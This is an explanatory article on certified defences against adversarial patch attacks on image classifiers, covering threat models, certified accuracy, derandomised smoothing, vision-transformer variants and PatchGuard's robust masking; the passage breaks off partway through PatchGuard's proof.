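# Certified defences against adversarial patches at inference time: derandomised smoothing, PatchGuard, interval bounds and image masking

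## What is a patch attack, and what does a certificate promise?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The better-known adversarial attacks change every pixel of a digital image by an amount too small to see. A patch is usually visible, but an attacker can print it as a sticker and put it on a road sign or another object. A certified defence is a classifier with a procedure for proving, image by image, that no patch up to a stated size can change its answer.

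Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) proposed the first certified defence against patches in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. It uses certified training, in which the developer trains the network with a loss computed from the proof so that the proofs become stronger. Interval bound propagation, which they adapted, and the related CROWN-IBP both work this way. Other defences, including derandomised smoothing, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser, get their guarantee at prediction time. They evaluate partial views of the image, or of the features a network extracts from it, so that a patch can corrupt only some of the results, and then combine those results.

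### What the attacker may do

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) trace patch attacks to a patch that Tom Brown and colleagues trained in 2017. The same patch worked on many different images and pushed the classifier towards a label the attacker chose. A later attack, LaVAN, used smaller patches, but they lost much of their effect when rotated or moved. An ordinary network has almost no resistance to a patch made for a specific image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and it misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 photographs.

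To prove anything, the defender first has to fix what the attacker may do. This is the threat model. Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and y its correct label. Let p be a grid of the same width and height, with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else, and let δ be the content of the patch. The attacked image is then

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original pixels remain. Inside it, nothing of the original has to survive. The attacker picks both p and δ: the patch may be any square of the permitted size at any position, including on top of the very object that decides the label, and its pixels may take any values from 0 to 1. Write A(x) for the set of all images that the attacker can reach from x in this way. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives at least one image in A(x) a label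 other than y.

Xiang and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the defence, the network's design and its trained weights. They count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Such an untargeted attack is easier to carry out than a targeted one, which has to produce a particular wrong label, so it is harder to defend against.

The defender knows only an upper limit on the size of the patch, and the proof does not cover patches that exceed it. The guarantee still holds for a smaller or oddly shaped patch that fits inside the permitted square because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, the attacker could always leave some pixels of the square unchanged. A patch with the same area as the square is not necessarily covered, since a 1×25 strip has as many pixels as a 5×5 square but does not fit inside it.

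### What the accuracy figures measure

A classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest logit. The attack succeeds if the logit of any wrong label exceeds that of the right one.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. A defence can lower it, because hiding or altering part of an image removes information even when the image has no patch.

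The defender wants to know the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). Testing every patch is infeasible. A 5×5 patch in a colour image has 75 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are more than 10^180 different patches for a single position. Researchers therefore bound the robust accuracy from above and below.

Researchers get an upper bound on a classifier's robustness by measuring its accuracy under a particular attack. An optimisation algorithm searches for a harmful patch for each image, and the researcher counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the search fails on an image, either no harmful patch exists or the algorithm missed one that a better algorithm might find. The count may therefore overestimate how many images are safe from every possible patch, but it can't underestimate it.

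Certified accuracy comes from below. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a checking procedure also issues a certificate, meaning a proof that f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). An image without a certificate may be perfectly safe, because the check may simply be too crude to prove it. On the same set of test images, then:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

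No later attack can reduce the figure on the left, because the proof covers every member of A(x), including patches nobody yet knows how to construct, and does not depend on how the attacker searches. For this reason, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, saw no need to test their defence with an attack. A mistake in the proof or code could still undo the result, as could an attacker who steps outside the threat model.

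The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies a good deal. One of the networks that Chiang and colleagues trained with interval bounds had 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy, which leaves little doubt about the true value between them. The uncertainty is slightly larger than the four-point gap suggests, because they ran the attack on a sample of 400 images. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, report 85.7% under attack and 60.0% certified for a network protected by PatchCleanser. They optimised their patches against the undefended network rather than the defence, so the 85.7% probably overstates the true value, though their data don't show by how much.

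### Why researchers wanted proofs

Before 2020, defenders mostly tried to clean the image before the classifier received it. Chiang and colleagues tested two such methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Pixel values tend to jump sharply between neighbouring pixels inside an adversarial patch, so Local Gradient Smoothing darkens each pixel in proportion to the size of the jump there. It replaces the image x with x ⊙ (1 − λg(x)), where g(x) is the normalised size of the jump at each pixel and λ sets the strength of the darkening. Digital Watermarking instead measures how strongly the classifier's loss (its measure of error) responds to a change in each pixel, and blanks out regions where strong responses cluster.

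The attack was the standard iterative fast gradient sign method. It computes the direction in which to change each pixel of the patch to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step that way and repeats. In the first round, the attacker ignored the defence and computed these directions for the bare classifier. Both defences did roughly as well as their inventors had reported. In the second round, the attacker took the defence into account. For Local Gradient Smoothing, the attacker only had to include the smoothing step when computing the directions. The blanking step in Digital Watermarking has no usable derivative, so Chiang and colleagues ran the defence normally to get the classifier's output, then treated it as if it had left the image unchanged when working backwards from that output to the pixels.

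| Patch size | Local Gradient Smoothing, defence ignored | Local Gradient Smoothing, defence taken into account | Digital Watermarking, defence ignored | Digital Watermarking, defence taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

These are accuracies against a weak attacker who could place patches only in the corners of the image. The original tests of the defences used the same restriction.

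Chiang and colleagues then allowed the patch to be anywhere in the image, using the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. With 5×5 patches, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 0.5% for Local Gradient Smoothing and from 59.3% to 15.6% for Digital Watermarking. Both ended up below the 24.9% that the interval-bound network could guarantee, although that guarantee came with a clean accuracy of only 33.9%. Digital Watermarking scored just 45.3% on clean images, less than under the naive attack, because it always removes part of the image. That part is likely to be the patch if there is one, but otherwise the method removes a piece of the object.

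Five years later the pattern still held in large part. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences without proofs and two with proofs, for systems that locate people in an image. An attacker who knew the defence could get past many of the nine. Local Gradient Smoothing failed once the attacker also optimised the patch to be smooth, while PAD, which relies on a large segmentation model, stayed fairly robust. The benchmark also provides the best practical argument against certified defences, which did worse against a standard attack designed without knowledge of the defence. The two certified defences had detection scores around 70 out of 100, while PAD and another uncertified method, NutNet, stayed above 80. Whether a proof is worth the lower score depends mainly on whether one expects attackers to study the defence.

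### Where the computation goes

A defence may need computation for training, for prediction, or for the check that issues the certificate. Papers often report the amount for only one of these, so it helps to consider them separately.

Training happens before anyone uses the classifier. Chiang and colleagues needed about 46 hours on one graphics processor to train a small network on CIFAR-10 while accounting for every position of a 5×5 patch. The trained network evaluates each image once, so it predicts as fast as any other network of its size.

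Prediction requires computation for every image. PatchCleanser runs an ordinary classifier on copies of the image with different parts hidden. In the usual setting it uses 36 masks, so it needs at least 36 evaluations per image, and more if the predictions disagree.

The check is a separate procedure. To certify one image with 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues evaluate the classifier on the image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, for a total of 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 evaluations. The classifier must label the image correctly in all 666. The interval-bound network predicts quickly, but its check is also long because it has to cover all 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions of a 5×5 patch in a CIFAR-10 image.

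*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) builds this separation into its definition of a certified defence, which consists of an inference (prediction) procedure and a certification procedure. The certification procedure is "only used for evaluation", so a user who only wants a label never has to run it.

The check is also confined to the laboratory because it compares the classifier's answers with the correct label, which an image from a camera in use does not have. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify only labelled test images and state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer on individual images encountered in real-world use. Published certified accuracies come from labelled, unattacked images. The proof for each test image is exact, but the percentage is only an estimate of how a deployed system would do on new images, and a good one only if the new images resemble the test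 set. An image that already carries a patch raises a different problem, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) address in *MRCert*.

### The standard tests

Most papers report results for the same two settings, which makes comparison possible.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel colour images, with 10,000 images for testing. The standard patch is a 5×5 square, which covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%. Many papers add an easier test with a 2×2 patch, which covers 0.4%.

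ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which researchers usually scale and crop to 224×224 pixels. The standard patch is a square covering 2% of the image. It measures 32×32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR-10 image, and can lie in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. Papers often report results for 1% and 3% patches as well. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still used all of these sizes, so its results can be compared with those from 2020. Patches cover nearly the same percentages of the image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the tasks differ, since random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

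A recovery certificate guarantees that the defended classifier returns the right label under any patch in the threat model. A detection certificate guarantees only that the classifier either returns the right label or raises an alert.

Detection is the weaker promise. An attacker can exploit it by constantly triggering alerts, which Xiang and colleagues consider a serious flaw for systems such as a car with no human driver to take over. *PatchCensor* (2021) argues for settling for detection because recovering the correct label may be impossible for any method if the patch covers the one part of the image that determines it.

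## How does derandomised smoothing certify a prediction?

Derandomised smoothing is a recovery defence that runs an ordinary network on one narrow band of the image at a time, with the rest hidden. It repeats this for every position of the band, counts each answer as one vote and returns the label with the most votes. A small patch overlaps only a few of the bands, so it can change only a few votes. If the winning label's lead is larger than the patch could erase, no patch of that size can change the result.

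Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the method in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. They call the hiding step "ablation" and the network that labels the partial images the "base classifier".

### From scattered pixels to bands

Derandomised smoothing grew out of randomised ablation, an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi against an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. Randomised ablation keeps k pixels chosen at random, hides the others and classifies what remains. It repeats this thousands of times with new random choices and returns the most common label. An m×m patch is a special case of this attack with m² changed pixels, so randomised ablation already gives some guarantee against patches.

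Let Δ be the probability that a random choice of k pixels includes at least one attacked pixel. For an image of h×w pixels,

Δ = 1 − C(hw − m², k) / C(hw, k) ≈ km² / hw

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If the chosen pixels miss the patch, the base classifier receives the same input as before and gives the same answer. The attacker can therefore change its answer with probability at most Δ. A label that the base classifier returns with probability above 0.5 + Δ on the clean image keeps its majority after any attack.

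This works badly against patches. With 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify 13.3% of images when they kept 25 of the 1,024 pixels, and none when they kept 50. With 50 pixels, Δ is about 0.72, so the base classifier would have to return the right label with a probability above 1.22, which is impossible. With 25 pixels, Δ is about 0.46, so the probability has to exceed 0.96 even though the classifier sees only 25 scattered pixels.

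Scattered pixels are more likely than adjacent ones to include part of the patch, because adjacent pixels tend to fall inside or outside it together. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four scattered pixels include an attacked one with probability 0.463, while a 2×2 block does so in 16 of its 64 positions, or with probability 0.25. The difference grows with the number of pixels. A band four columns wide in a CIFAR-10 image contains 128 pixels and overlaps a 5×5 patch in a quarter of its positions. The same number of scattered pixels would include part of the patch about 97% of the time.

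There are also far fewer bands than random selections. A 28×28 image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has about 4 × 10^73 possible selections of 45 pixels, so a defender can only sample them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands of a given width, one for each starting column, and 1,024 square blocks of a given size, so the defender can classify all of them and count the votes exactly. This removes the randomness, which is why the method is called "derandomised", and makes the guarantee certain, whereas with sampling it holds with 95% confidence.

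### The column rule

Let the image be w columns wide and the band s columns wide. A band that reaches the right edge of the image continues from the left edge, so there are exactly w bands. Write f_c(x, j) = 1 if the base classifier votes for label c on the band that starts at column j of image x, and 0 if it does not. The total for label c is

n_c(x) = f_c(x, 1) + f_c(x, 2) + … + f_c(x, w)

and the defended classifier returns the label with the highest total. If two labels tie, it returns the one with the lower number in the list of labels.

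Now suppose that a patch occupies columns a to a + m − 1. The band starting at column j covers columns j to j + s − 1. The two overlap when j is at least a − s + 1 and at most a + m − 1, which leaves m + s − 1 possible values of j. All the other bands contain the same pixels as before the attack and produce the same votes. In each band that the patch touches, the worst the attacker can do is to take a vote from the leading label and give it to a rival, which shortens the lead by two. Label c is therefore safe if, for every other label c′,

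n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2(m + s − 1) + t

where t is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. This last term deals with ties. If the attack can bring two labels level, the one with the lower number wins, so the other needs an extra vote to be safe.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. The rule would still be valid if the classifier were badly trained or untrained, but few images would then get a certificate for the right label.

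The patch's height doesn't appear in the rule either, so a certificate for 5×5 patches also covers any patch up to five columns wide, even a stripe from the top of the image to the bottom. With bands four pixels wide, a vertical strip one pixel wide and 25 tall touches only four bands, while the same strip laid horizontally touches 28.

With square blocks of s×s pixels, the same argument applies horizontally and vertically. A patch touches (m + s − 1)² of the hw blocks, so the leading label must be ahead by 2(m + s − 1)² votes, plus the same tie term.

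Derandomised smoothing needs no extra evaluations to check an image, because the votes that decide the label also give the lead. PatchCleanser needs hundreds. The patch size m is used only when comparing the lead with the rule, so the defender can classify images without fixing a patch size, then use each lead to calculate the widest patch that the prediction withstands.

### Working it through on CIFAR-10

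CIFAR-10 images are 32 columns wide, and the best band width Levine and Feizi found was s = 4. A patch with m = 5 touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so to be certified, the top label must be ahead by at least 16 votes, or 17 if the rival has a lower class number. Cat is usually numbered 3 and dog 5. The vote counts below are invented.

| Votes | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
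| dog 26, cat 6 | 20 | dog 18, cat 14 | yes |
| dog 23, cat 9 | 14 | dog 15, cat 17 | no |
| dog 24, cat 8 | 16 | 16 each, cat wins the tie | no |
| cat 24, dog 8 | 16 | 16 each, cat wins the tie | yes |

The 26 votes for dog would also be enough against a patch six columns wide, which touches nine bands and so requires a lead of 19 votes. A patch seven columns wide requires a lead of 21.

The largest possible lead is 32, when every band votes for the same label and no other label gets a vote. This limits the patch width the method can certify against. At m = 13, a patch touches 16 bands and the rule requires a lead of 32, so a unanimous vote is just enough for the label with the lowest number. Any other label needs a lead of 33 and cannot be certified. From m = 14, no vote can give a certificate. In general, the method cannot certify any prediction once a patch touches more than half of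 the bands.

Several patches use up this margin quickly. Two separate 5×5 patches can touch 16 bands between them, and then almost no prediction on CIFAR-10 can be certified. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence for images with more than one patch, partly on the grounds that smoothing makes assumptions about the size and placement of patches, and it illustrates this objection with irregular, scattered artefacts in medical images. Placement is not a problem for a single patch, which may lie anywhere under the column rule.

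### What exact counting gains

Levine and Feizi compared randomised and derandomised column smoothing on CIFAR-10 to measure the benefit of counting votes exactly. For the randomised version, they drew 10,000 random bands per image and certified the leading label if its share of the votes was above 0.5 + Δ with 95% confidence. At the best band width, this certified 50.4% of their validation images. The derandomised version, which counted each of the 32 bands once, certified 57.4%. In both versions, each band counted as one vote for the base classifier's top label.

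Sampling error probably accounts for only a small part of the seven points. With 10,000 draws the error is below one percentage point, while a single band makes up three points of the vote. The difference between the two versions' rules seems to matter more. The randomised version compares the leader with all the other labels combined, because estimating each rival's share separately would add more error. The exact version needs to compare it only with the strongest rival. Suppose dog gets 20 votes, and cat, deer, frog and horse get three each. Dog leads by 17, which is enough against a 5×5 patch, but its 62.5% share of the votes is well below the 75% that the majority rule requires.

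### Width, shape and abstention

A wider band contains more of the object, so the base classifier makes fewer mistakes. But each extra column also means one more band that the patch can touch, and two more votes that the leader needs. Levine and Feizi measured the balance for 5×5 patches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images:

| Band width | Bands touched | Lead needed (before tie term) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
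|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

The narrowest and widest bands in the table both do surprisingly well. When each band is a single column of pixels, about 3% of the image, the vote gives the right label for nearly three quarters of the images. With bands 11 columns wide, the right label has to win at least 30 of the 32 bands to get a certificate, yet 45% of images are still certified. Certified accuracy changes little between widths 3 and 6, so a defender who cares about accuracy on clean images can choose a wider band within that range. The best width also hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can serve for a range of patches.

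Columns certified more images than blocks did, with 58.1% against 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and 53.2% against 44.0% on MNIST. The best block size on CIFAR-10 was 12×12 pixels. A 5×5 patch touches 256 of the 1,024 such blocks, which is a quarter, the same fraction as for four-column bands, and each block shows slightly more pixels than a band. The number of views touched therefore doesn't explain the difference. On MNIST, where Levine and Feizi compared the base classifiers directly, the network was much more accurate on bands than on blocks of about the same area. A plausible reason is that a band runs the full height of the image and usually crosses the object, while a block in a corner may show only background. Direction matters too, at least for digits, as horizontal bands certified only 45.3% on MNIST. Blocks are also slower because there are many more of them. Evaluating 5,000 CIFAR-10 images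 took Levine and Feizi 851 seconds with blocks and 31 seconds with columns.

One could also invert the block, hiding a square and showing everything around it. *ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, shows why this fails for recovery. A 200×200 mask on a 224×224 image leaves only about a fifth of the pixels visible, yet a 32×32 patch is still at least partly visible in about 40% of mask positions. The leading label would therefore need a lead of about 80% of all votes.

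In the version that Levine and Feizi recommend, the base classifier votes for every label whose score in a band reaches a threshold θ. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so with θ = 0.3 it can vote for as many as three labels, or for none if no score reaches 0.3. The proof still works because a band that the patch touches can still take at most one vote from the leading label and give at most one to a rival.

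Abstaining raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, using the best band width in each case. Many bands of a digit image are completely black, and a network that must output a label for a black band gives an arbitrary one, usually wrong. Photographs have something in almost every band, and on CIFAR-10 abstaining raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%. With blocks instead of bands, it made the CIFAR-10 result slightly worse.

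Some of the MNIST results also show that a certificate is of little use when the classifier is inaccurate. With blocks of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels and no abstention, clean and certified accuracy were both 10.8%, evidently because the network predicted the same digit for every image. No patch can change such a classifier's prediction, but the prediction is right only about a tenth of the time.

### Training the base classifier

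A network that has only seen whole photographs is poor at recognising an object from a narrow strip, so Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablated images. For each batch, they picked one random band position, hid everything outside the band and minimised the ordinary classification loss. This loss does not depend on the certificate, which is the main difference from certified training.

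Hidden pixels need a value that differs from every real colour, including black, which also occurs in photographs. Levine and Feizi increased the number of colour channels from three to six to represent this value. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes over the data and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 60. Both networks were standard apart from the extra input channels.

Certified accuracy depends a good deal on how well this training goes. Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, repeated the ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-50 and kept the best network from training instead of the last one. Certified accuracy against 2% patches was 18.3%, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

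### Fewer tokens and fewer bands

On ImageNet the method evaluates the classifier 224 times per image, and most of the computation goes into processing hidden pixels. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has to process these pixels because it slides its filters over the whole grid, but a vision transformer can skip hidden parts of the image. It cuts the image into squares, typically of 16×16 pixels, and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its self-attention layers compare the tokens with one another and accept any number of them, so the defender can leave out the tokens for squares that are completely hidden.

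Salman and colleagues use this in their Smoothed ViT. For each band, they first compute the tokens with their positions, then drop every token whose square is completely hidden and run the rest of the network on those that remain. A 224×224 image has 196 tokens, and a band 19 pixels wide leaves 28 or 42 of them, depending on where it falls. The computation per evaluation drops roughly in proportion, and the accuracy on bands hardly changes.

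They also used only every tenth band. If r is the step between neighbouring bands, a patch touches about (m + s − 1) / r of them, rounded up, and the leading class must be ahead by more than twice that number of votes. The table gives their results on ImageNet. ViT-S is a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, and ViT-B is a larger one.

| Base classifier and bands | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
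|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, width 19 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, width 19 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B, width 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, width 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, width 19, every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S raised certified accuracy against 2% patches by 13 percentage points and made the defence ten times faster. Salman and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to self-attention, which can connect distant parts of the band from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network's receptive field grows layer by layer through the blank area.

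Skipping bands reduces certified accuracy most for the smallest patches, because the number of bands a patch can touch is rounded up. A 1% patch is about 24 pixels wide and touches 42 of the 224 bands. If only every tenth band is used, the count is 4.2, which rounds up to five, the same as for a 2% patch, so both get the same certified accuracy. The rounding formula can also undercount at the edges. Since 224 is not a multiple of 10, two of the bands start only four pixels apart where the image wraps round. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge can therefore touch six bands, and a sound check has to allow for six there.

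Widening the bands at test time, without retraining, raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by four points and left its certified accuracy almost unchanged. The lead needed against a 2% patch rose from 100 votes to 136, but the votes also became more accurate. The best width was much more clearly defined on CIFAR-10.

ECViT, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, divides the image into adjacent bands and restricts self-attention to the tokens within each band, so a single pass through the network yields the votes of several bands. With bands 37 pixels wide, one pass covers seven of them, and 37 passes with shifted starting points replace the original 224. The proof still holds because no information crosses from one band to another. If a layer mixed tokens from different bands, one patch could affect every vote.

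ECViT also trains the network in three stages meant to prepare it for thin bands. Chen and colleagues first hide about 40% of the image and train the network to reconstruct the whole image as tokens supplied by another, already trained network. Next they show it 30% of the image and have it reconstruct 60%. Finally they show it a single band and have it reconstruct 30%. The network also learns to classify the images in every stage. With 19-pixel bands, certified accuracy against 2% patches was 38.0% with one of these stages, 39.7% with two and 40.7% with all three.

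Chen and colleagues compare this with an ordinary ViT-B, which certified only 28.7% in the same voting scheme. That baseline looks weak, since Salman and colleagues got 38.3% from a ViT-B with the same band width. ECViT gains about two points of certified accuracy and four of clean accuracy over Salman and colleagues' ViT-B, which is still useful but much less than the 12-point gain in certified accuracy in the original comparison.

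Li and colleagues reached nearly the same certified accuracy with less effort. They began with a masked autoencoder, a transformer already trained to fill in missing parts of images, and trained it on random bands for 30 passes over ImageNet. This gave 40.3% certified accuracy against 2% patches, and 60 passes gave 41.4%. Using a larger network helped more than doubling the passes. With every fifth band, the larger version certified 45.4% and the base version 39.6%. They also proved the voting rule in a general form. If an attack can change the answers of at most M classifiers in a set, a lead of more than 2M votes is safe, whatever the classifiers are. Defenders can therefore change the shape or spacing of the views, as long as they correctly count how many a patch can touch.

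Recent papers still object to the loss of clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues, in *MRCert*, give it as their reason for building on masking instead, and *Filtered-ViT* also objects to the computation needed for inference. The loss depends heavily on the network. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet without the defence, so smoothing lowered its accuracy by 25 points. ViT-B fell from 81.8% to 73.2% with the wider bands, and ECViT reached 78.6%.

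Small objects remain difficult for any of these networks. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer if the distinguishing detail occupies a small region, because most bands will miss it. With 19-pixel bands, an object 40 pixels wide appears in 58 of the 224 bands, while a certificate against a 32-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 100 votes. The bands that show the object can't provide that lead on their own, so many bands that show only background must also vote for the right label.

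### Counting the votes more tightly

Requiring a lead of 2(m + s − 1) allows for the worst case, in which every band touched by the patch had voted for the leader. The CIFAR-10 image with 23 votes for dog and 9 for cat just missed a certificate under this rule. But if the cat votes are spread so that any four neighbouring bands include at least one, the eight bands touched by the patch include at least two. The patch can then turn at most six dog votes, wherever it lies, and dog still wins by 17 to 15. This check has to go through the patch positions one by one to see which votes each affects, but it needs no further runs of the network. PatchGuard counts in this way and adds a masking rule.

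*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that show several answers, such as a shopping app that lists the products most similar to a photo. Certification then means checking whether the right label stays among the top k. Earlier checks compared that label with one rival at a time, so they counted the attacker's votes several times.

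Their example has 17 views, nine of which vote for panda, four for cat and four for dog, and a patch that touches three of the panda views. Panda is left with six certain votes. The attacker's three votes could lift either cat or dog to seven, so checking each rival separately can't rule out panda coming third. But the attacker can't give the same vote to both rivals. Bringing both up to six would take four votes, so at this position panda is sure to stay in the top two. Their method, CostCert, calculates the fewest votes needed to bring enough rivals level, and certifies the image if this is more than the attacker controls at every position.

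CostCert's advantage is largest for big patches. With 96×96-pixel patches on ImageNet, which cover 18% of the image, the one-at-a-time check certified no images, while CostCert certified up to 57.3%, depending on k. CostCert offers little or no advantage for a classifier that returns a single label, because the attacker only has to raise one other label above the true one.

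## How does PatchGuard certify a prediction?

PatchGuard is a recovery defence that limits how far a patch's influence spreads inside the network. Each internal feature of the network depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a small block of features. For each class, PatchGuard removes the block that supports the class most strongly, then returns the class with the most support left. Derandomised smoothing confines the patch in a similar way but runs the network once per band, whereas the version of PatchGuard that Xiang and colleagues prefer runs it only once per image.

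### Why small patches fool ordinary networks

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers computed from one region of the image, called its receptive field. The network averages the features over the grid, and a final linear layer converts the average into one logit per class. Applying the final layer to each feature before averaging gives the same logits, because both steps are linear. This order also gives each grid position's contribution to each class, which Xiang and colleagues call class evidence.

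Xiang and colleagues used this to examine their attack on ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels. On ImageNet, the share of grid positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% on clean images to 84.4% under attack. On ImageNette, an easier dataset of ten ImageNet classes, it rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. They attribute the increase mainly to ResNet-50's receptive fields. These measure 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so almost any patch lies inside most of them. The patch doesn't change every feature, because a feature depends much more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges.

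The other weakness is averaging, because a few extreme values can determine the result. The attacked images had extremely high evidence for the wrong class at some positions. If 99 positions each favour the right class by 1, a single position that favours a wrong class by 100 outweighs them all. A defence therefore needs a safer way to combine the evidence as well as smaller receptive fields.

### BagNet

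Xiang and colleagues used BagNet, a network from interpretability research. Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* to make it easy to trace how each part of an image affects the answer. They kept most of ResNet-50's design but replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. A 3×3 filter widens the receptive field because it combines each position with its neighbours, while a 1×1 filter processes each position separately. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

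BagNet averages the evidence from these small regions and ignores how they are arranged. Brendel and Bethge estimate that a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for a bicycle than a photo of a complete bicycle. Some of the evidence comes from outside the object. Anglers often hold up tench, a kind of fish, for photos, so the evidence for that class often comes from their fingers.

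Even so, the correct class was among BagNet-33's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012. The loss is larger if only the top label counts. Xiang and colleagues measured 56.5% for BagNet-17, about 20 points below ResNet-50, and PatchGuard can't recover this lost accuracy.

A patch can corrupt a feature only if it overlaps the feature's receptive field. Let the patch be p pixels wide and the receptive fields r pixels wide, and let s now be the distance in pixels between neighbouring fields. The patch overlaps a field at p + r − 1 possible starting points along each axis, but the network has a field at only every s-th of them. It therefore reaches at most

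w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. BagNet-17 has r = 17 and s = 8, so for a 32-pixel patch w = 48 / 8 = 6. Its grid for a 224×224 image has 26×26 features. The patch covers 2% of the pixels and can corrupt a 6×6 window, or 36 of the 676 features, which is about 5%.

### Robust masking

Xiang and colleagues call their rule for combining the evidence robust masking. First, it sets all negative evidence to zero. For each class c, it then adds up the evidence in every w×w window of the grid, finds the window with the highest sum and removes it. The class is left with

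S_c = (all evidence for c) − (evidence for c in its strongest window)

and the defended classifier returns the class with the highest S_c. The removed window can be in a different place for each class.

If negative values were not set to zero first, an attacker could give the correct class very negative evidence at a few positions, and a search for the strongest window would not find them. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of an undefended BagNet-17 on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.5%. Positive evidence has no upper limit by default.

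The rule always removes something, even from an image without a patch. This does little harm on ImageNette because the evidence is usually spread over much of the object. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6×6 window at every possible position in turn, average accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. For 7.3% of images, removing the window from at least one position led to a wrong label, but 4.1% of images were already misclassified with nothing removed.

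The rule also has a threshold T between 0 and 1. PatchGuard removes a class's strongest window only if that window holds more than a fraction T of the class's total evidence. The default is T = 0, so PatchGuard always removes the window.

### The limit on a rival's evidence

To make a wrong class win, an attacker has to raise the evidence for it, but robust masking removes large amounts of evidence concentrated in one window. Xiang and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on the evidence that can remain for any wrong class.

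Suppose that the patch corrupts a certain window. Let t be the rival class's evidence outside this window, which the attacker can't change, and e the evidence that the attacker plants inside it. Let e′ be the rival's evidence in the window that PatchGuard removes. The rival keeps t + e − e′, and there are four cases:

- PatchGuard removes exactly the corrupted window. Then e′ = e, and the rival keeps t.
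- PatchGuard removes a window that does not overlap the corrupted one. It always picks the strongest, so e′ is at least e and the rival keeps at most t.
- PatchGuard removes a window that partly overlaps the corrupted one. Some planted evidence survives, but e′ must again be at least e. The surviving planted evidence can therefore be no greater than the genuine evidence removed in its place, and the rival keeps at most t.
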